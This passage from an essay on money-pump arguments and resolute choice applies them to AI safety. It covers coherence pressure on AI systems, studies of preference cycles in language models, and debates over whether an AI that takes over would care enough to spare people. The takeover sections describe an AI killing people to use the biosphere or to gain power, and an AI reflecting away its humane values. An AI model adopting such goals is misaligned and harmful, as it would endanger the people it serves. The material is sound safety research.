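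Gustafsson agrees that Kay isn't acting against a preference here, but he can't see what would be irrational about leaving the plan. She ruled out the six-day holiday only because she could have had seven days, and that is no longer possible. In an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about a policy of this kind, which he identified as the conservative approach, he likewise told a critic that what the agent could have chosen earlier should not concern it now.

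Michael Bratman's work on planning offers a reply. People need plans to achieve anything complicated, and plans help only if people take them seriously. Bratman therefore thinks there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan when nothing is wrong with it. Kay has decided to take the course and has no better idea, which gives her a reason to take it that doesn't depend on the lost holiday. Mr. S. can't use this defence, because he always prefers some other option to the one he planned for.

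### Success as a test

Gauthier and McClennen each defend a way of choosing by its results. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, examines the assumption behind both arguments, that a way of choosing is rational if and only if it is successful. McClennen called this pragmatic foundationalism.

When chance is involved, success is neither necessary nor sufficient for having chosen well. Suppose someone who cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, turns down $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $100. Whether she wins or loses doesn't show whether she chose well. Verbeek argues that the same is true when someone makes a series of choices whose results are certain.

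He draws on an objection by David Velleman. People can choose an action or a plan for its results, but to choose their way of choosing for its results, they already need some way of choosing. If they use the method under examination, they assume what they set out to show. In the money pump, each chooser assesses resolute choice by the method he already uses. A sophisticated chooser who evaluates it at the last node will find that it gets him A when he could have had C, while a resolute chooser will find that it got him A when he would otherwise have paid $20 for it.

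Cyclic preferences make the test even harder to apply. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute Mr. S. can keep A, a naive one may take B, and a myopic one takes C. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so ranking the three ways of choosing by their results produces the same cycle. Success can establish only that the sophisticated chooser, who ends up with A less $20, has done worse than he needed to.

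Verbeek thinks that any of the three procedures he discusses, which he calls myopic, sophisticated and resolute, can be acceptable in the right circumstances, and that success is one of several considerations that have to fit together. His view allows resolute choice but doesn't require it.

### Blaming the preferences or the way of choosing

The Upfront Money Pump shows that an agent can't have cyclic preferences, reason by backward induction and also be safe from exploitation. It doesn't show whether the preferences or the reasoning is irrational. One could even reverse Gustafsson's principle about luck and argue that if cyclic preferences are rational, then a way of choosing that makes people with them pay for what they already have is irrational, however rarely they meet an exploiter.

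Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument that backward induction is sound. He made a similar point about his pump for people like Kay in the forum exchange, where he said that his case consists of the pump, which assumes separability, and a defence of separability. The objections to the six accounts serve as his defence of separability.

An example from the same book makes it harder to attribute the problem entirely to preferences. The dean offers Mr. S. an endless series of trades and pays him a dollar for each one he accepts. Mr. S. can stop whenever he likes and keep the money, but if he never stops, he has to return it all and pay an extra dollar. He prefers more money to less, so his preferences are not cyclic.

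Gustafsson tentatively suggests that Mr. S. should refuse the first dollar. Any reason to accept it supports either accepting every later dollar, which would be ruinous, or stopping at some arbitrary number. Once he reached that number, he would have no reason to care that he had picked it. A resolute Mr. S. could plan to stop after a million trades, and would leave with a million dollars. A later stopping point would have earned him more, but nobody questions his preference for a million dollars over nothing.

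Gustafsson doesn't count a forgone gain as exploitation. Still, the preferences in this case are faultless. If Mr. S. leaves with nothing, it is because he can't give weight to an arbitrary plan after making it.

Thoma's work raises the more basic question of what makes a result bad for the agent. If we judge only by Mr. S.'s preferences among whole results, A less $20 doesn't stand out, because he prefers something else to each of the others too. It is bad because he wanted the $20 and got nothing for giving it up. In the 2017 dissertation, Thoma argues that the money pump argument is appealing because of basic desires like this one, although its defenders usually present it in terms of preferences over outcomes. If basic desires are the standard, preferences can misrepresent them, and acting against a preference isn't always irrational.

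The 2024 article gives further reasons for this view. People form preferences between options near the end of deliberation, after considering what is good and bad about each, and they can make mistakes in putting those considerations together. Thoma also discusses a principle of Andreou's, which forbids choices that lead to one outcome when another was available that was better in one respect and otherwise the same. This directly rules out ending up with A less $20. Thoma argues that preferences alone can't justify the principle, because someone who mistakenly preferred A less $20 to A would still be irrational to end up with it.

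In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, Andreou (2023) bases the need for restraint partly on appraisals of outcomes as good or terrible. These appraisals alone would not stop Mr. S. from paying $20, and for Andreou the principle fills this gap.

These arguments help to explain why paying is a mistake, but they don't explain why Mr. S. should refuse C. His preference for C over A may represent his desires accurately. Thoma's dissertation also criticizes the usual argument for acting against one's preferences, which is that resisting temptation is rational because the agent does better by their own standards. Thoma argues that this fails if preferences are the standard of success. If basic desires are the standard, the argument is mostly unnecessary, since resisting can be rational simply because the tempting preference misrepresents what the agent wants.

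The most recent money pump does not advance this dispute. In their January 2026 paper on people who care whether they know the odds of a bet, Elga and Gustafsson mention resolute choice only in a footnote, which lists its defenders and refers readers to Rabinowicz and to Gustafsson's book for replies.

A resolute person could escape the main money pump, in which people pay to avoid information that would make them swap one bet for another. She could refuse to pay, learn the information, and keep her original bet. But her preferences among the bets would have changed by then, while Mr. S.'s stay the same, so she would find it harder than he does to explain why she should still follow her earlier plan.

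Elga and Gustafsson conclude that such preferences are irrational if being open to a money pump is a mark of irrationality. In another footnote, they say that a full case would have to answer the many objections to that inference and show that suitable preferences of other kinds are not open to money pumps. Without the second result, an agent that gave up the offending preferences might still be open to exploitation.

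## 2023 to 2026: whether AI agents would have to repair their cycles

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, while AI safety researchers have used them to predict what capable AI systems will be like. An AI system might keep an irrational preference that did no harm, or lose a rational one whose drawbacks were too great. The prediction therefore depends on whether resolute choice would stop the losses and what drawbacks it would have. Whether Mr. S.'s last refusal is rational matters less, because developers might be able to train an AI system to refuse even if refusing is irrational.

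### Pennies and taxi fares

The best-known versions of the argument come from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he imagines somebody whose cyclic preferences among pizza toppings lead them to pay a penny and end up with the mushroom slice they were about to get anyway. He calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the first slice does strictly better.

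Yudkowsky had already turned this idea into a prediction about AI in 2015, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He describes an agent that pays $50 for each taxi ride from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, and ends up $150 poorer. The agent may notice the waste and modify itself. If it doesn't, its programmers may modify it. Training could also remove the behaviour without anybody thinking about coherence, because wasteful behaviour earns less reward.

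Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence would take too much computing. He predicts only that humans won't be able to name in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimised agent, since the agent could find and remove anything that humans can find with so little effort.

Other agents may add to the pressure. According to *Agency and Coherence*, coherent agents have a reason to exploit incoherent ones, whereas mindless surroundings produce situations at random. Grace (2021) defends the idea of such a pressure against critics in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. But it need not affect every system. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* mentions possible entities that have no preferences that their choices could thwart.

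A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether a cyclic agent would see any loss to correct. Each taxi ride was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, so the critic asked why it should care more about the missing $150 than about the three improvements. Yudkowsky answers by assuming that the agent has a coherent preference for money alongside its incoherent preference for places. It then prefers being in Berkeley to being in Berkeley with $150 less. Its programmers can also object to the taxi bill, regardless of the agent's view.

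All these pressures push the agent to stop its losses, which it could do without repairing its preferences. Yudkowsky allows for incoherence that does no damage and so isn't worth even a little computing power to remove. A preference cycle might be an example if resolute choice protected the agent against any series of offers it was likely to meet, and took fewer resources than repair.

### Thornley on the missing theorems

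People who make this argument often say that "coherence theorems" prove part of it. These theorems supposedly show that an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded, in an essay titled *There are no coherence theorems*, that none of them shows this.

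The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, but it does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern exploitation but restrict only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but its proof starts from complete and transitive preferences. Thornley accepts that there are money pump arguments for the axioms, but these rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses, which may be false of AI systems.

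In the comments, a critic replied with a small theorem that does cover cycles. It assumes that a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, and that no round trip has a positive total price, so nobody can pump the agent for money. If the agent would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it must then require payment to move from 3 back to 1. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that an agent without cycles may still be far from maximising expected utility.

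For an agent with cyclic preferences, the more important limitation is that the function gives each move a single price, regardless of what the agent has done before or what offers it expects next. This describes a myopic chooser. No such function describes a sophisticated Mr. S., who in the standard pump pays $20 for C if the dean has announced three offers but refuses if the dean has announced only two. The critic acknowledged that the theorem left out any dependence on time.

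### Bales on the price of coherence

In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales accepted that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable, but doubted that capable AI systems would always avoid exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like those of Condorcet's voters. The boards survive, so perhaps cycles do them little harm or voting has benefits that make up for it. The example is only suggestive, because boards can refuse to reopen settled questions, and something like resolute choice may be protecting them.

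Bales also thinks immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it looks. A pump harms an agent only if someone runs it, and that person must know the agent's preferences and be able to supply what it wants. Someone who can't use a pump may still be able to lie to the agent, threaten it or trade on better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

Repair also has drawbacks. It takes effort that the developers could have used to teach the system something else, such as how to reason about financial markets. And suppose an AI system with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C to A.

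This gives such a system some reason to keep its cyclic preferences and instead change how it chooses, if it can. But resolute choice may have a similar drawback. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute Mr. S. who plans to keep A also ends up with A when he could have had C. He gives up C only when he is following a plan, whereas a repaired agent would choose A over C every time.

Bales ends with a weaker prediction, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in the situations they are most likely to meet and where that risk is serious. A system could still have cyclic preferences among options it rarely trades.

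### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposed that agents whose preferences have gaps should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Kay, who couldn't rank a beach holiday against a painting course, could use this rule to avoid ending up with a shorter holiday, without ever having to act against a preference.

Thornley proved that this holds generally for an agent that knows the coming offers, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the rule requires C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A.

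With a cycle, the step that uses transitivity fails, because Mr. S. prefers C to A and so had a good reason to give up A. The rule then requires him to keep C when he would rather have B. Thornley didn't propose the rule for cyclic preferences, and it works badly when the dean repeats his offers:

| Visit | Offer | Already turned down | May he accept? | May he refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C less $20 | Nothing | Yes, and he does | Yes |
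| 2 | B less $40 | A | No, he prefers A | Yes, so he keeps C less $20 |
| 3 | B less $40 again | A and B less $40 | No, he prefers A | No, he prefers B less $40 to C less $20 |

On the third visit, the rule permits none of his options. If he instead refuses on the first visit, the rule requires him to take C on the second and lets him keep C on the third, but on a fourth visit it again permits none of his options.

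Mr. S. arguably hasn't turned B down while the dean is still offering it, in which case he can keep C throughout these visits. But the dean can withdraw B after the second visit and offer A less $40 on the third. The rule then forbids him to take A less $40, because he gave up A, and to keep C less $20, because he gave up B less $40.

The rule can even make him pay to swap A for B, a post he likes less. Suppose he refuses C on the first visit, and the dean then offers him B for $20. The rule forbids him to keep A, because he prefers C to A and has already turned C down. So he has to take B, which the rule permits because he prefers it to C even after paying the $20.

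Yet the same rule saves him from the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose he refuses to pay the $20. At the second node he isn't allowed to take B, because he prefers the A less $20 he has just turned down. At the third he isn't allowed to take C, because he prefers B, which he has also turned down. He is allowed to keep A, which he prefers to both options he has turned down. He can predict all this at the start, so he doesn't pay.

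A narrower rule is never to accept a costlier version of something one has already given up, such as A− after giving up A. This rule always leaves Mr. S. a permitted choice, because he can refuse any offer. When the dean repeats his offers, Mr. S. ends with B less $40. If he has traded on the first two visits, he must refuse A less $60 on the last, although he prefers it to what he holds.

But the narrower rule fails in the Upfront Money Pump. When the dean asks for $20 at the first node, Mr. S. still has A, so he hasn't yet given it up. He expects to take B if he refuses, so he pays.

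| Rule | Repeated offers | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Never take anything worse than an option already turned down | Can leave him with no permitted choice | Keeps A, and would turn down C at the last node |
| Never accept a costlier version of something already given up | Ends with B less $40 | Pays $20 to keep A |

A third rule would forbid him to pay for anything he could keep by refusing every offer. This rule would protect him from both pumps, as might be expected from Cubitt and Sugden's earlier result that an agent can be invulnerable to money pumps without being consistent. In the Upfront Money Pump, he would refuse to pay and then take B, even though he prefers A minus $20 to B.

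So each rule works only where Mr. S. is willing to choose against a preference. Developers could train an AI system to follow one of these rules, and the system would then behave like a resolute chooser in the cases the rule covers.

### What the agent knows and remembers

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows all the trades in advance. If it doesn't, Thornley, like Schick, would blame its losses on ignorance. That is a good reply in an argument about rationality, but an ignorant AI system would still lose money. In a later forum exchange, Thornley was less convinced that it was reasonable to assume advance knowledge when predicting how advanced AI systems will behave. Without that assumption, Thornley thought, there may be reason to expect these systems to have transitive preferences after all.

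A sophisticated chooser depends heavily on knowing what offers are coming. If Mr. S. uses backward induction but hears of each offer only when the dean makes it, he treats each one as the last. He then makes all three trades in the standard pump and loses $60, as a myopic chooser would. Making a plan also requires some idea of what is coming, but not an exact one. He might plan to make at most two trades without knowing when the offers will come.

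The narrower memory rule doesn't require Mr. S. to predict later offers. He could take C and then B as the offers arrived, and when the dean offered A less $60, he would only have to remember that he once had A. Not knowing about later offers also protects him from the Upfront Money Pump, because he has no reason to pay $20 to keep A unless he expects to lose it. An agent that follows this rule and never knows which offers are coming is therefore safe from both of the dean's schemes.

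However, the agent has to recognise what it gave up. An AI system that treats each conversation separately won't remember last week's trade unless its developer keeps a record. An exploiter could also make each offer to a different copy of the system, or describe A− so differently that the system doesn't recognise it. Bales adds that an adversary might obtain an AI system's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation easier. The adversary might then know more about the system's future choices than the system did.

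### Updateless agents

People on forums such as LessWrong often explain resolute choice as the ability to commit to a policy, and connect it with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent identifies the policy that would have been best according to its original beliefs and does what that policy prescribes for its present situation.

The standard example is a bet on a fair coin with someone who can reliably predict what you would do. If the coin lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

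Like a resolute chooser, an updateless agent gives up separability. But a resolute chooser needs to have adopted a plan. If you first hear of the bet after the coin has landed, you have no plan to keep to, and the definition of resolute choice does not require you to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that would have been best. It resembles White's self-torturer, who must respect the plans that were reasonable at the start even if he never made any.

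In one exchange, a participant called a decision theory dynamically stable if agents who follow it always act the same way as agents who follow its resolute version. Another replied that McClennen's account was unclear on what being resolute involves, because he sometimes seems to mean an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to earlier parts of the decision tree. An agent could have either without the other. Someone who can bind himself by an act of will may ignore the past whenever he hasn't done so, and someone who cares about lost options may be unable to bind himself.

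Updatelessness by itself does little for Mr. S., because he learns nothing between the dean's visits and so has nothing to update on. His cycle leaves him with no best policy, so he would still need something like the uncovered-choice rule to pick one. If he picked one that kept A, he would follow it to the end, just as a resolute chooser would.

The idea weakens one argument for repair. A forum commenter pointed out that an updateless agent ranks policies using a single fixed set of beliefs, so it isn't clear why rationality should require coherent preferences among the gambles it would face under other beliefs. Money pump arguments depend on a series of separate choices, but an agent that settles its whole policy at once makes only one choice.

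### Cycles in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for cyclic preferences in large language models. They asked models to compare outcomes from a list of 500 and checked random sets of three for cycles. Larger models had fewer cycles, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but this doesn't show that the threat of exploitation was the cause.

The rates also depend on the model and the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions. After preferring answer A to B and B to C, GPT-4o completed the cycle by preferring C to A 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. A judge who chose at random would have done so half the time. All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

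Moral comparisons seem to produce more cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices between moral violations fitted any ranking of seven principles, such as authority. It sorted the violations into six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. At the four most severe levels, Llama 4's choices fitted a transitive ranking in only one of eight sets.

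By contrast, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve models' choices between investment portfolios were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models saw only an expected return and a standard deviation for each portfolio, and answered immediately with a single letter. It may be easier for a model to apply the same standard every time when each option has only two numbers to weigh.

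Their choices were less stable in other ways. Moving a portfolio within the menu, or adding a clearly worse third portfolio, could change how strongly a model favoured it. Buchanan and Foster say this matters only when a model is nearly indifferent. In those cases, though, whoever writes the menu could influence the result.

### One ordering or several

Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model has cyclic preferences, since it may be answering partly at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven models with publicly downloadable weights. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders with four different wordings.

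Suppose a model has one ranking and adds the same kind of random error to every item. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this condition than such error could explain, for every model and task they tested, even with the wording and order held fixed.

However, a model can fail their test without having cyclic preferences. It would fail if it favoured A over B and B over C but picked A over C 75% of the time. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 5.7% of triples failed the test, but the share with cycles could be much smaller. They did find some cycles. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete.

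Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and answer from a different one each time. Assuming several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than assuming one. But a single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B in three of the four tasks, yet it failed the test in those tasks too, so having several rankings can't explain those failures.

If their suggestion is right, such a model is more like the couple with the cottage than like Mr. S., because its successive choices follow different rankings. Suppose it is equally likely to use A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A or C ≻ A ≻ B. It will then prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. If it starts with A and picks a ranking at random for each offer, it will trade A for C, C for B, and B for A about 30% of the time. If it keeps the same ranking throughout, it will never make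 all three trades. It could therefore protect itself by using one ranking for each series of offers, without giving up any of its rankings.

Cycles could also enter through training data. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that Condorcet's paradox can arise among the people who judge a model's answers. Developers often use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Scores can't form a cycle, so this method is in effect an attempt to repair cycles before anyone has tried to exploit the system. Some models still show cycles, which suggests that the repair is incomplete or that some cycles have another source.

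None of these researchers measured what a model would lose in a series of trades. To do so, they would have to let it hold something and choose whether to pay for each exchange, as Hey and Lotito's students could in their decision trees. They could announce the whole series to some models and reveal the offers to others one at a time. The Upfront Money Pump would be a useful test because a model with cyclic preferences would have a reason to pay the fee only if it looked ahead.

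## 2023 to 2026: a weak preference under each way of choosing

A language model that paid the fee would lose very little. A more serious worry is that an advanced AI system might lose whatever slight concern it had for people. Such a concern would be a weak preference term, which decides a choice only when stronger considerations are nearly balanced. If the concern is part of a preference cycle, pressure towards coherence could remove it, unless the system can stop its losses by changing how it chooses.

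### Would an AI care a little?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligent AI with no concern for people would kill them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because people left alive might build a rival to it. He rejected the common reply that the AI would surely care about people a tiny bit, enough to leave them alone. He thought that making an AI care even that much, once it was extremely capable and had reflected on its values, was "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

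Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should ask how much the AI would gain by killing us. Christiano guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, since keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for keeping us alive would be enough for the AI to spare us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought people would spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He also suspected that most minds don't have very simple and coherent preferences. He could accept an estimate as low as 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not 10%.

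Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he thought it might then build an improved imitation of us, and he would still count that as killing us.

He and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this point in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that getting some human values into an AI is not the same as giving it all our values with a low weight. An AI with a weak preference for free people getting what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Its other preferences would also interfere. Another part of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, points out that people campaign for pandas but neglect the giant earwig, and that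 many would alter parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly produce people without loneliness or music.

One answer is that a helper doesn't need a perfect understanding of what is good for people, because it can ask them and stop if they object. That is reassuring only if the AI's slight concern is for what people actually ask for, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

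Ryan Greenblatt gave estimates for the more hopeful view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimated that an AI in full control could keep people alive using less than a billionth of its eventual resources. He put the chance that it would have at least a small motivation to do so at 85%, either because it cared or because others, such as aliens, would reward it. He thought there was a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has such a motivation and that it is enough. A commenter on the post put the chance of an AI acquiring the right preference from training at about 1%. Both figures are mostly judgement.

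Greenblatt's 70% applies only to deaths that are a by-product of industrial expansion. He doubted that slight care would stop an AI from killing people if killing them helped it take power. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks people would fight back, and so are unlikely to die as a by-product. In a fight, the AI's stronger considerations would no longer be nearly balanced, so a weak preference would not affect its choice.

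An AI that cares slightly about human welfare can avoid cyclic preferences by giving that welfare a small fixed weight in a consistent utility function. A cycle can arise if the AI instead ignores small differences in whatever it cares about most. Rabinowicz describes people who take a short cut across a lawn. Each crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems better. But after enough crossings the lawn looks worse than it did at the start, and they care more about its appearance than about the time they saved.

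### One agent in two money pumps

Suppose that when two options differ by at least 2 units of resources, an agent prefers the one with more. When they differ by less, it prefers the one with higher human welfare, or the one with more resources if welfare is equal.

| Option | Resources | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| B | 101 | 2 |
| C | 102 | 1 |
| A− | 99.5 | 3 |

A and B differ by only 1 unit of resources, so the agent goes by welfare and prefers A to B. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But C has 2 more units than A, so the agent prefers C to A. Its preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

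The agent prefers A to A−, which has the same welfare and fewer resources. It also prefers A− to B, because it ignores the gap of 1.5, and C to A−, because it doesn't ignore a gap of 2.5. These preferences make both main pumps work.

In the standard pump, the agent starts with A, and an exploiter offers it C, then B, then A−, stopping if the agent refuses. In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter offers A−, then B, then C, stopping if the agent accepts.

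| Chooser | Standard pump | Human welfare | Upfront pump | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A− | 3 | C | 1 |
| Sophisticated | C | 1 | A− | 3 |
| Resolute | A, B or C | 3, 2 or 1 | A, B or C | 3, 2 or 1 |

As with Mr. S., looking ahead keeps the agent from paying in the standard pump but makes it pay in the upfront one. The resolute agent can plan for A, B or C in either pump, provided its cycle is benign and it uses the uncovered-choice rule.

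People do best when the myopic or sophisticated agent loses half a unit of resources to the exploiter, and worst when it escapes exploitation, but only because the exploiter charges in resources. If the charge were half a unit of welfare instead, A− would have 100 resources and a welfare of 2.5. The agent's preferences would form the same pattern, and both pumps would work and leave people worse off.

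Resolute choice stops the loss without weakening the agent's concern for people. An agent that sticks to its plan despite an unchanged preference still prefers A to B, for the same reason as before. But the policy doesn't guarantee that people benefit. Each plan requires the agent to turn down one option it prefers to its goal, and that option is the same in both pumps.

| Plan | What it turns down | Resources, compared with that option | Human welfare, compared with that option |
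|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | C | 2 less | 2 more |
| Get B | A− | 1.5 more | 1 less |
| Get C | B | 1 more | 1 less |

Only the plan to keep A favours people. In the other two, the agent sticks to a plan against its own concern for welfare.

The agent's pairwise preferences don't settle which plan to pick, because the uncovered-choice rule permits all three results. If it broke the tie by resources, it would end with C in both pumps, and if by welfare, it would keep A. Appraisals of the kind Andreou describes could also help, since an agent that found a welfare of 1 terrible could rule out C, but we can't tell from its pairwise preferences alone whether it would.

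### Keeping a preference and acting on it

Most choices are not part of a money pump. If somebody offers the agent A or B, it takes A, giving up a unit of resources for a unit of human welfare. An agent repaired to care only about resources takes B. So people are better off with the unrepaired agent in this choice, whichever plan it would have picked in a money pump.

But the agent can repair its preferences without losing its concern for people. It has to reverse at least one of its three preferences, but it can choose which. It might decide that a unit of welfare is worth some fixed amount of resources. If that amount is more than 1, it will rank A above B and B above C. Its concern is then no longer weak, since a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh any loss of resources. If the amount is less than 1, it will rank C first and prefer B to A.

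The agent could also sort resources into bands, for instance from 100 up to just under 102, and use welfare to rank options only within a band. It would then rank C above A and A above B. These preferences contain no cycle, and the agent still chooses A over B, but it has no good reason to start a band at 100 rather than 101.

The unrepaired agent's concern is also less secure than its choice of A suggests. Suppose it faces a hundred separate choices between A and B, and applies its rule to the totals. It always prefers one more A, since that leaves it with only 1 unit less of resources. But it prefers a hundred Bs to a hundred As, because the As would leave it with 100 units less. Quinn's self-torturer likewise prefers to take each step but would rather be at the start than at the end.

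A myopic agent chooses A all hundred times. A sophisticated agent does too, because whatever it expects to do later, choosing A once more now gives a total it prefers. But a resolute agent that plans the whole series with the uncovered-choice rule chooses A at most twice, because the rule excludes any plan with more than two choices of A. This method lets the agent keep A in a money pump, but here it leaves the agent's concern for people with almost no effect, even though the agent still prefers A to B in a single choice.

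This result depends on the fixed margin of 2 units. If the agent ignored any difference of less than 2%, it would ignore 100 units out of about 10,000 and plan to choose A every time. The distinction between a fixed amount and a share also matters in the dispute about slight care. Christiano and Greenblatt both state the resources needed to spare people as a share of what the AI has. An AI willing to give up a small share of whatever it had might spare them, but one willing to give up only a small fixed amount might not, because a billionth of vast resources is still a large amount.

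A preference can also have no effect because whoever holds it never acts on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never pursue tiny priorities well when these take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive but never act on that motivation.

Researchers have begun to compare the preferences of language models with their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices of seven models in each of four areas, such as animals and countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, and the models also passed tests of transitivity. But as the title indicates, such consistent preferences may not work as incentives.

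### What could undo the policy

To keep A in the upfront pump, the resolute agent must remember at the third offer that it planned to refuse. If it forgets, it takes C and welfare falls to 1. Planning and remembering must also reduce welfare by less than half a unit, or the agent could do just as well by paying the exploiter. The evidence about such losses comes from people, whose resolve tends to weaken over longer periods, and Hey and Panaccione tested resolve over only two stages. Any estimate of the losses for an AI system would be guesswork. Its developers could store its plans in a file so that it wouldn't forget them, but it could still choose C.

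Training might favour an agent with simpler preferences. There is some evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles (Mazeika et al., 2025). *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles on questions from Quora. Some models strongly favour whichever option appears in a particular position, which can produce cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On a second set of tasks, the correlation without them was only −0.25.

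*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences stayed coherent when the statements they were comparing varied systematically. Coherence did not improve steadily with model size. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size.

Even a clear trend towards fewer cycles would not show that training removes weak preferences. The agent in the example could lose its cycle by caring more about people. A reward model's scores can't form a cycle, so any scores it gave A, B and C would conflict with at least one of the agent's preferences. If the people who judged the agent's behaviour valued concern for others, A might score higher than C.

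If training rewarded only resources, resolute choice would do little to protect the agent's concern for people. It can prevent the loss of half a unit in a pump, but the agent still gives up a whole unit whenever it chooses A over B in an ordinary choice. Training could therefore weaken that concern even if the agent never met an exploiter. No one knows how quickly this would happen if the loss were as small as a billionth of the agent's resources.

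A successor might inherit the agent's preferences without its plan. Suppose the agent refuses A− and B, intending to keep A, but its developers replace it with a new version before the third offer. The new version prefers C to A and has no plan to refuse, so it takes C. If the first agent foresees this, it can no longer count on keeping A. The uncovered-choice rule then permits it to pay for A−, because keeping A was the only option that ruled out paying. An updateless successor could work out the plan, but only if it knew about the earlier offers and broke ties in the same way. Both the danger and how often an AI system would face it are conjecture. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that AI systems will want to improve themselves, but developers may replace them anyway.

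The agent might also come to regard its cycle as a fault, even if the cycle never left it worse off. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI with an impulse of curiosity. If the AI isn't attached to the impulse, it may replace it with an explicit calculation of the value of new information. The agent in the illustration might similarly decide that ignoring gaps under 2 was a crude way of saving effort, and start counting every unit. It would then prefer B to A, and welfare would matter only when resources were exactly equal.

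*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* warns that any progress in giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" once the AI began to reflect. It supports this prediction with arguments rather than experiments, and acknowledges that current systems can't rewrite themselves at will.

They also hold that an AI will fix only what it considers a flaw given its current preferences. This partly protects a weak preference, because the agent would consult that preference when deciding whether to remove it. Suppose the agent expects only one more choice between A and B. Removing its concern for people would gain it 1 unit of resources but lose 1 unit of welfare, so it would rather keep the concern. But if it expects two such choices, removing the concern would gain it 2 units of resources, and it would rather remove it.
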